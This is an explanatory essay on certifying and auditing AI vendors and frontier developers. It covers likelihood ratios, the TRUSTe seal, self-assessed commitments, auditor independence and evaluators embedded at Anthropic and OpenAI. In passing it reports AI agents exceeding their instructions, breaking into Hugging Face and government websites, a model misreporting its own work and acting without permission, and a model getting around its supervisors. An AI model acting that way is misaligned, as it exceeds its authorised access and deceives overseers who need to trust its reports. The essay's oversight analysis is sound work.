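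The IVO model could start without Congress, because a state can license verifiers and attach benefits under its own law. A developer that disliked the terms could decline to take part. Requiring every frontier developer in the country to join would almost certainly take a federal law.

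## Self-assessment and how much a pass should change a reader's mind

However closely a government supervises a certification scheme, a hospital or regulator still has to decide how far to believe a certificate. That should depend mainly on how easily a company that breaks the rules could have got the same one. If almost any such company could, a pass means little, even if every company that follows the rules also passes.

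The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how many times likelier a compliant company is to pass than a non-compliant one:

*likelihood ratio = chance that a compliant company passes ÷ chance that a non-compliant company passes*

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, is simplest in odds. A 50% chance of compliance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then a multiplication:

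*odds of compliance after a pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio*

Here is an example with invented figures. A hospital thinks a vendor is as likely to comply as not, which means odds of 1 to 1. The vendor then passes a lax test, which 95% of compliant vendors pass and 60% of non-compliant ones. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, so the hospital should raise its estimate of the chance of compliance from 50% to only about 61%. If the vendor had instead passed a strict test, which 90% of compliant vendors pass and 10% of non-compliant ones, the ratio would be 9 and the estimate should rise to 90%. A pass on the strict test is much stronger evidence of compliance, although that test also fails more compliant vendors.

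How much a pass should change the hospital's mind also depends on its starting belief. If only one vendor in ten complies, a pass on the strict test raises the chance that a vendor complies from 10% to just 50%. If the hospital was already 90% sure of a vendor, a pass on the lax test raises that to about 93%, a gain too small to justify the auditor's fee.

A fail on the lax test is almost as informative as a fail on the strict one. Only 5% of compliant vendors fail the lax test, against 40% of the others, so a fail should cut the hospital's estimate of the chance that a vendor is compliant from 50% to 11%. A fail on the strict test would cut it to 10%. But a vendor that fails a voluntary audit can usually keep quiet about it, so buyers seldom learn of a fail, which is the only result of a lax audit that would change their minds.

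Several certificates can provide more evidence than one if they are independent. Two passes on separate lax tests multiply the odds by about 2.5, which raises the hospital's confidence to 71%. It would take five such passes to match one pass on the strict test. But if the auditors all read the same policy documents, the later passes add almost no evidence.

The ratio also depends on what the reader wants to know, so the same certificate can be worth more to a regulator than to a hospital. An audit of how a company records its risks might be hard to pass without keeping records, so a pass would be useful evidence for a regulator checking whether the company keeps them. But the company might easily pass the same audit while selling a hospital a program that leaves out patients' allergies.

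### Who applies

In that calculation, every vendor took the test. In a voluntary scheme, vendors choose whether to apply, and those that do may be worse than those that don't, a problem economists call adverse selection. A vendor with twenty satisfied hospitals can offer references and may not bother with certification, but one with a poor program and no references needs it much more.

Suppose that half of 100 vendors are compliant, and that 40% of the compliant vendors and 80% of the others apply for the lax certificate. These figures are also invented.

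| | Compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 50 | 50 |
| Apply | 20 | 40 |
| Pass the lax test | 19 | 24 |
| Have no certificate | 31 | 26 |

Of the 43 certified vendors, 19 comply, or about 44%, compared with 54% of the uncertified vendors. A hospital that insisted on the certificate would be less likely to get a compliant vendor than one that picked at random, and even less likely than one that avoided certified vendors. The test did some good, because only a third of the applicants were compliant before they took it, but it wasn't strict enough to make up for such a weak group of applicants.

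A stricter test would reverse the result. With the same applicants, it passes 18 compliant vendors and 4 others, so 82% of certified vendors comply. Changing who applies could also reverse it. If a law or a large buyer made all 100 vendors take the lax test, the figure would return to 61%. Even if applying stayed voluntary, the lax certificate would be a mildly good sign once compliant vendors applied at least 63% as often as the others.

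Stricter audits may also improve the pool of applicants. Say an audit costs $20,000 and a certificate brings in $100,000 of extra profit. A non-compliant vendor with a 60% chance of passing can expect to gain $40,000 by applying. If its chance is 10%, it can expect to lose $10,000, so it should stay away, while a compliant vendor still gains from applying. This only works if non-compliant vendors know they are non-compliant, because an overconfident one will apply anyway.

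Retakes make a pass weaker evidence. If a non-compliant vendor can sit the strict test three times without changing anything, and luck decides each attempt separately, its chance of passing at least once rises from 10% to 27%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to less than 4. A vendor that fixes its program between attempts may deserve its eventual pass. A buyer would want to know which happened, but a certificate doesn't normally list failed attempts.

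### The TRUSTe seal

Measuring a real certificate's likelihood ratio requires an independent way to find out which holders deserve it. Edelman (2009) did this for website privacy seals in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which a group of reputable companies founded because they preferred private certification to rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

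Edelman looked up about half a million of the most visited websites in data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave every web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that came back. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers to scan for spyware, and checked sites for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman then compared these results with TRUSTe's list of members.

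Of the 924 sites in the sample with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified sites. These counts imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less than before, even though the seal was meant to raise confidence.

Certified sites may do worse in tests partly because they tend to be large and complicated, with more places to find a fault. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the seal was still a bad sign, though a weaker one. It was also still a bad sign after he adjusted for a site's traffic and type.

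This seems to be because TRUSTe mostly relied on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The sites it certified also paid its fees, which were up to $7,999 a year.

TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. None of its first few dozen members in 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were sites that failed. Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so this comparison assumes that sites that were bad in 2006 had always been bad. If so, later applicants benefited from a reputation that the early members had built. The same could happen to a new AI certificate, since well-known companies are often the first to hold one.

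A rival seal, BBBOnLine, was harder to get. An applicant had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaint-handling record and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. The theory predicts this for a stricter test, but with only three such sites the difference was not statistically significant. In Edelman's own table, the difference reverses among sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnLine also stayed small. It had issued 631 certificates in all and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new ones.

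A fair criticism of Edelman's measure of trustworthiness is that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spyware or the amount of email a site could send, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Both points seem right. The study shows that the seal misled people about what they cared about, but not that TRUSTe's members broke its rules. The hospital is in the same position as those users when it takes a management certificate as a sign that summaries are accurate.

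TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. To answer the criticism, TRUSTe would need to show that bad sites fail much more often than good ones, not just that some applicants fail. In the invented example above, 28% of applicants fail the lax test and the certificate is still a bad sign.

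The changes required for certification are a better argument in its favor. Certification may well have improved the sites that got it while still leaving them worse than the average site without a seal. The clean-air study of ISO 14001 pointed to a similar pattern. That improvement should matter to a regulator deciding whether to encourage a scheme, but a buyer choosing between two vendors should care about which one is better now.

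TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member every year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, a problem that Edelman's data could not reveal. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its process. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

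PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports that, according to TRUSTe, the missed reviews were fewer than 10% of those due and involved clients on multiyear contracts. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, added that 90% of these clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe reviewed them every other year. Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that Babel regretted that the company had not lived up to "our own standards" but called the problems isolated. If TRUSTe's account is accurate, most seals were backed by a completed review. But visitors could not tell which ones, so they had to trust every seal a little less.

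The payment works out to less than $200 for each review that the FTC said TRUSTe had skipped, which may be less than a review would have cost. The final order made further deception much riskier, with penalties of up to $16,000 per violation, but it came after the skipped reviews.

### Scoring the companies' promises

Self-assessment is even easier to pass than the lax test, because the company chooses the questions and grades its own answers. AI companies have made many public promises on this basis. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

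Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "internal red-teaming" (the company attacks its own model to find faults) and "insider threat detection program". A company scored a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately and settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

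The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed a year after most of the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. All sixteen had signed the same promises, so the signatures had a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule, and a reader could not use them to predict which companies would do more.

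Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio. Half of the companies received full marks because they made no such images or audio. The other eight averaged 84%.

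These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security systems. Still, at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for weight security, so the others could probably have said more without making their weights easier to steal.

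A company could also earn a point easily. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it has partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected. They deliberately gave every company credit for a constructive step, whatever else it did. A high score therefore means that a company has published evidence of many useful steps, but it is much weaker evidence about the company's conduct as a whole.

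The scoring also shows how much room for interpretation a vague promise leaves. Even with a written rubric and no stake in the result, the two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. One commitment, "empowering trust and safety teams", could mean giving a team the power to stop a launch or only a slightly larger budget, and a company assessing itself could honestly give itself full marks for either.

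The researchers stopped collecting information on 31 December 2024, so the scores are nearly two years old. A buyer in late 2026 should not use them to rank today's developers.

### A model that failed its maker's tests

Companies' internal tests can count as evidence only if companies sometimes fail their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes it as a delay, but either way OpenAI did not release the model as planned.

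Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. In OpenAI's tests, however, it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The article quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

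This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch. Before September, an outsider could reasonably have suspected that OpenAI would approve any model it finished training. A company gains little by inventing faults in its own product, so people can usually believe it when it reports some. The decision was also expensive, since it kept a more capable model out of OpenAI's two best-known products. Readers can now learn more from a pass, because an earlier model failed.

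One failure doesn't show how strict the tests are, though. Reports of the decision give no passing score, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results. A model can evidently pass despite serious faults. Milwaukee Sun notes that OpenAI had said GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, sometimes gets around the people supervising it.

The circumstances were also unusual. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. With that much attention on it, OpenAI had more to lose from a bad release than usual, so we can't tell from this case whether the tests are as strict when nobody is watching.

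OpenAI had already given itself an unwelcome grade that month, when *Path to Astra* rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the launch had slipped by some weeks because the company paused everything after its agents broke into Hugging Face, then took extra time over safety. The grade is slightly weaker evidence of candour than the shelved release, because customers also learn from a "Critical" rating that the model is extremely good at finding security flaws.

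Self-assessments can also lead companies to opposite decisions. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work on models days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Both may have been right, because their models and safeguards differed. But each company was judging itself, so outsiders had very little evidence for deciding which, if either, was being careless.

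### When a company's own word counts

Suppose the hospital's vendor writes on its website that it "takes patient safety extremely seriously". Any vendor could write this, so the hospital should ignore it. Now suppose the vendor writes that three nurses checked 2,000 summaries from version 4.2 in March and found 31 that left out an allergy. It lets any customer inspect the nurses' records, and it promises to refund a year's fees to a hospital whose own check of 500 summaries finds an error rate above 3%. This is still self-assessment, since nobody outside the company has examined anything, but a vendor with a bad program would find it much harder to make these statements.

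The figures are useful because a reader can check whether they are wrong. A hospital can compare 31 in 2,000 with what it sees on its own wards, and it can tell whether version 4.2 is the one it is about to buy. Wang and colleagues say public commitments should be checkable too, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit the company. A promise to guard model weights means little from a firm that mostly uses other companies' models.

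A vendor that reports a false figure risks being caught if hospitals can check it against the nurses' records. Not every hospital has to check, as long as the vendor can't predict which ones will. For public commitments, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each one and whether they changed anything because of it. Customers can do some checking of this kind with the public questionnaires in the first tier of STAR for AI, but only where the answers are specific enough to be false.

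The refund matters because a lie has to cost the vendor more than it earns. If a false claim would win the vendor $300,000 in business, and customers would discover it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $3 million to make lying unprofitable on average. A refund of one hospital's fees would fall far short of that, although lost customers and lawsuits might make up the difference. A much smaller penalty is enough when customers are likely to discover a lie, so a vendor that makes its claims easy to check gives buyers more reason to believe them.

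None of this helps with faults the company doesn't know about. Fortune reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, and then added more monitoring of its agents. During that week, OpenAI could have sincerely told a customer that it knew of no such incident. The vendor's nurses could make the same kind of mistake if the program was dropping allergies from handwritten records and they checked only typed ones.

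## Auditor independence and who pays the auditor

An outside auditor could have caught the nurses' mistake by asking to see some handwritten records. Whether an auditor asks depends partly on what it would lose by finding a problem. In most voluntary schemes, the company that wants the certificate chooses the auditor, agrees the scope, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year. The hospital most wants to know about missing allergies, but it doesn't pay the auditor and usually never speaks to it.

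This "auditee pays" arrangement can affect the judgment of honest people. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore gave 139 professional auditors the same accounting problems to judge. They asked some to imagine that the company had hired them, and others that a firm doing business with the company had. The first group was about 30% more likely to decide that the accounts followed the rules, although no real fee was at stake.

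### What the client controls

A vendor can shop around for a lenient auditor before hiring one. If a strict test passes 10% of non-compliant vendors, a non-compliant vendor that sounds out five auditors has a 41% chance of finding at least one who would pass it, assuming the auditors' errors are unrelated. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 9 to about 2.4, and the buyer sees the certificate without learning that the vendor approached four other auditors. Clive Lennox's *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) found signs of this in financial auditing. It estimated which opinions UK companies would have received if they had made the opposite choice about switching auditors, and concluded that their actual choices got them more favorable opinions.

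The vendor also negotiates the scope of the audit. An auditor who examines only typed records can write an accurate report that misses every fault in the handwritten ones. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about frontier models, which outsiders often tested only in their final version, shortly before release. Apollo argues that this testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it does this kind of testing and wants deeper access, but the argument holds in this case because OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal test.

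The hope of winning next year's contract can also compromise an auditor's independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many AI assessors are small and could come to rely on regular work from a single developer. They add that assessors may own shares in the companies they examine, especially if they used to work there and can't sell yet, or may later take a job there. A tester who still held $2 million of a developer's stock, for example, would lose money if their finding delayed a launch.

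Consulting creates a bigger temptation because it can bring in more money than the audit. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. An Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

AI evaluation already has possible conflicts of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models.

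### Why reputation only partly helps

Auditors often argue that a firm that passes bad clients will lose the reputation its business depends on. Arthur Andersen's collapse supports this. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and its clients left within months of the Enron scandal. But Enron's investors and employees had already lost their savings. The threat of losing clients also deters an auditor only if someone is likely to find the fault and trace it back to the audit. If an AI-written patient summary leaves out an allergy and the patient has a reaction, the hospital may never connect the two, let alone look up who audited the vendor.

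A reputation for leniency can also win an auditor customers. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, analysed 28 million of these tests. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often, and they were more likely to lose the drivers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted a pass rather than an accurate reading, and so does an AI vendor whose customers merely file the certificate. Reputation should do more to keep auditors accurate when the audit's readers lose money from its errors, as an insurer does.

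The compliance startup Delve may be an example of this pressure. Its former customers accuse it of using auditors who signed whatever they received. Delve still disputes the accusations, so the case does not show how often auditors sell passing results.

An ordinary conflict-of-interest check could miss an auditor's dependence on the company that refers its clients. Suppose a compliance platform refers 400 vendors a year to the same audit firm. No single vendor matters much to the firm, but if the firm fails too many of them, the platform may send all 400 elsewhere. The firm can truthfully tell a buyer that it doesn't depend on the vendor, and the buyer won't learn that it depends on the platform.

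### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when the client stops choosing and paying its auditor. A 1996 court order in the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit and send it to the state's pollution board. The board licensed the auditors, and the rules capped how many plants each could audit, but the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to change this for some plants, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

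The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set above the usual market rate;
- engineers from a separate organisation revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, a step known as a back-check;
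- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

A pass under the old system gave the board almost no evidence that a plant complied. The limit for particulates from a chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors' readings clustered just below it. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Even if every compliant plant passed, about 88% of the non-compliant ones must have passed too, so compliant plants were at most about 1.1 times as likely to pass as non-compliant ones.

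Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported honestly on the plants assigned to them while still giving false passes to the plants that paid them. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out that the new system had simply attracted better auditors.

The plants also cut their emissions of several air and water pollutants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is modest, but the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which the board was also most likely to punish. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because a regulator that could impose penalties was reading the reports, and a hospital buyer can't replicate that alone.

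The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say precisely how much each one contributed. A scheme that copies the central pool but skips the back-checks may not get the same result.

AI certification schemes use very little of the package. Under ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, the company still chooses and pays its auditor. AIUC runs quarterly tests itself, which are a little like back-checks because the auditor doesn't control them, but AIUC also issues the certificate and has an interest in selling more. Some frontier evaluators refuse payment from developers, but the developer still chooses the evaluator.

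Back-checks would be practical for the hospital's vendor. A second team of nurses could reread 200 of the summaries the auditor had accepted and count the missing allergies. Back-checks would work less well for a frontier developer, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model would deceive its developers. Two honest teams can therefore disagree about it, whereas engineers who put probes in the same chimney should get similar readings.

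### METR's terms with Anthropic

The nonprofit evaluator METR works at Anthropic without a fee. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff either. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI.

Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October 2026, and *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes them in detail in Ukrainian. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer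 data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

METR's first major report from inside the company came out three weeks later, with extensive redactions. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which seems much broader than the announced categories. METR had started the work in August, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could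 not discuss.

The report was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An outsider can check some of this against public benchmark scores but must largely trust METR's reading of the internal evidence.

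Redactions don't always matter this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could look for signs of misalignment. METR found that, except where the report said otherwise, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may well be more guarded about how fast they are improving, which competitors want to know, than about how their agents misbehave.

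Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Financial auditors check claims that have a standard form, but AI developers don't yet make such claims about safety, and researchers have no agreed way to test whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public, whereas Brundage and colleagues think much of it should stay confidential. Cotra's view is more convincing where experts can interpret the same data differently, because a conclusion published without the data then mainly reflects one team's judgment. Publishing the details of a safeguard that criminals want to defeat is much harder to justify.

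METR has publicly contradicted a company it reviewed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out, although METR did agree with the company on the conclusion that mattered more to it.

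Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside, since an accountant who had lived with or dated a client's staff would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks the team is too small, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

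The most serious objection seems to be that evaluators depend on companies for access. METR can do without Anthropic's money, but it can't assess Anthropic's internal models unless the company gives it access. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, much as a paid auditor does. Friendships are harder to judge, because the few hundred people who understand frontier models well tend to know one another. A rule excluding everyone with a friend at a developer might leave nobody competent to do the work.

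### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

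Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Its staff can use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted findings.

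The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one of these. If it found that this model lied to its testers far more than the released models did, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Apollo's published terms, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another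 way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and records, for four set questions | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | With approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Not covered in the published terms |
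| Possible redactions | Categories fixed in advance, though METR's first report allowed any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing from staff conversations without confirmation | Nothing about internal-only models |
| May explain the limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

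NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that this access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but it is less useful when an engineer wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

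METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The Frontier Model Forum calls help for a developer's own researchers supplementation, so a reader shouldn't count Goodfire as a fourth independent check, however good its work is.

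### The terms against AEF-1 and the proposed rules

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent AI evaluations. It applies to how the evaluator works rather than how the model behaves. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions at OpenAI. This should make the pilot's shortcomings easier to see, although AEF-1 gives Transluce no power to change OpenAI's terms.

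Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains that the AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's policy separates security vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit and a specific fix would close, from flaws in a model's behaviour. For security vulnerabilities, Transluce warns the developer before the public, much as cybersecurity researchers do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI, in its principles for assessors, also asks for time to fix findings before publication. A delay is clearly sensible if a published trick would let anyone extract instructions for a weapon, but it protects the company more than the public if the finding is that a model flatters its users.

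Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules on independence. Auditors would have to disclose every financial relationship, and people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have a cooling-off period. Engagements would follow standard terms, so that a company couldn't look for an auditor who accepted easier ones. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but couldn't influence its conclusions.

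OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which is a real step towards these rules. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has standard terms for evaluators. Apollo and Transluce agreed with OpenAI to different limits on what they can publish, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR. A developer that found METR's demands inconvenient could give the most sensitive work to another evaluator. So far, these evaluators have countered this mainly by publishing their terms, which at least lets readers see which terms each evaluator accepted.

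### Who could qualify, choose and pay the auditor

The White House accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, so it leaves auditor independence and payment to the companies. Desai warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before an assessment begins and to have their own work reviewed for quality.

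Accreditation is the most familiar answer to doubts about an auditor's independence. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, which was worth about £1 billion a year. Third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap set out plans for an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium that would start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Its standing is now uncertain. Keir Starmer's government published it in September 2025 and left office in 2026, and the official website labels it as that government's paper. The label doesn't cancel the plans, but a company should check for a newer statement before relying on them.

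Licensing auditors isn't enough to ensure accurate reports. The false readings in Gujarat came from auditors the pollution board had already approved. Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to test a model, but competent auditors still have the same reasons to please the client.

Koivula and Tlaie propose paying assessors from a common fund instead of having each frontier developer pay its own. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which by Koivula and Tlaie's estimate would come to $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. This looks like enough money. If an experienced tester costs $500,000 a year, a team of six costs about $1 million for four months, so even a $10 million contribution would pay for ten such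 teams.

Because developers would join the fund voluntarily, one that disliked its assessor could stop contributing. A few large contributors could also put pressure on the whole fund. Multi-year contracts paid in advance would reduce both problems. Rotation has a drawback too, because a new team may need months to learn a developer's systems.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect opt-in fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. This comes closest to the Gujarat system, since the developer would neither choose its auditor nor negotiate the fee. It would do the most to stop developers from shopping for auditors, provided they couldn't keep rejecting assignments until they got one they liked. However, an official could steer a lenient auditor to a favoured company. The federation partly acknowledges this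 political risk when it says that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A public lottery among auditors with the right skills would make such favouritism much harder, though with only three or four qualified teams, a developer could guess which one it would get.

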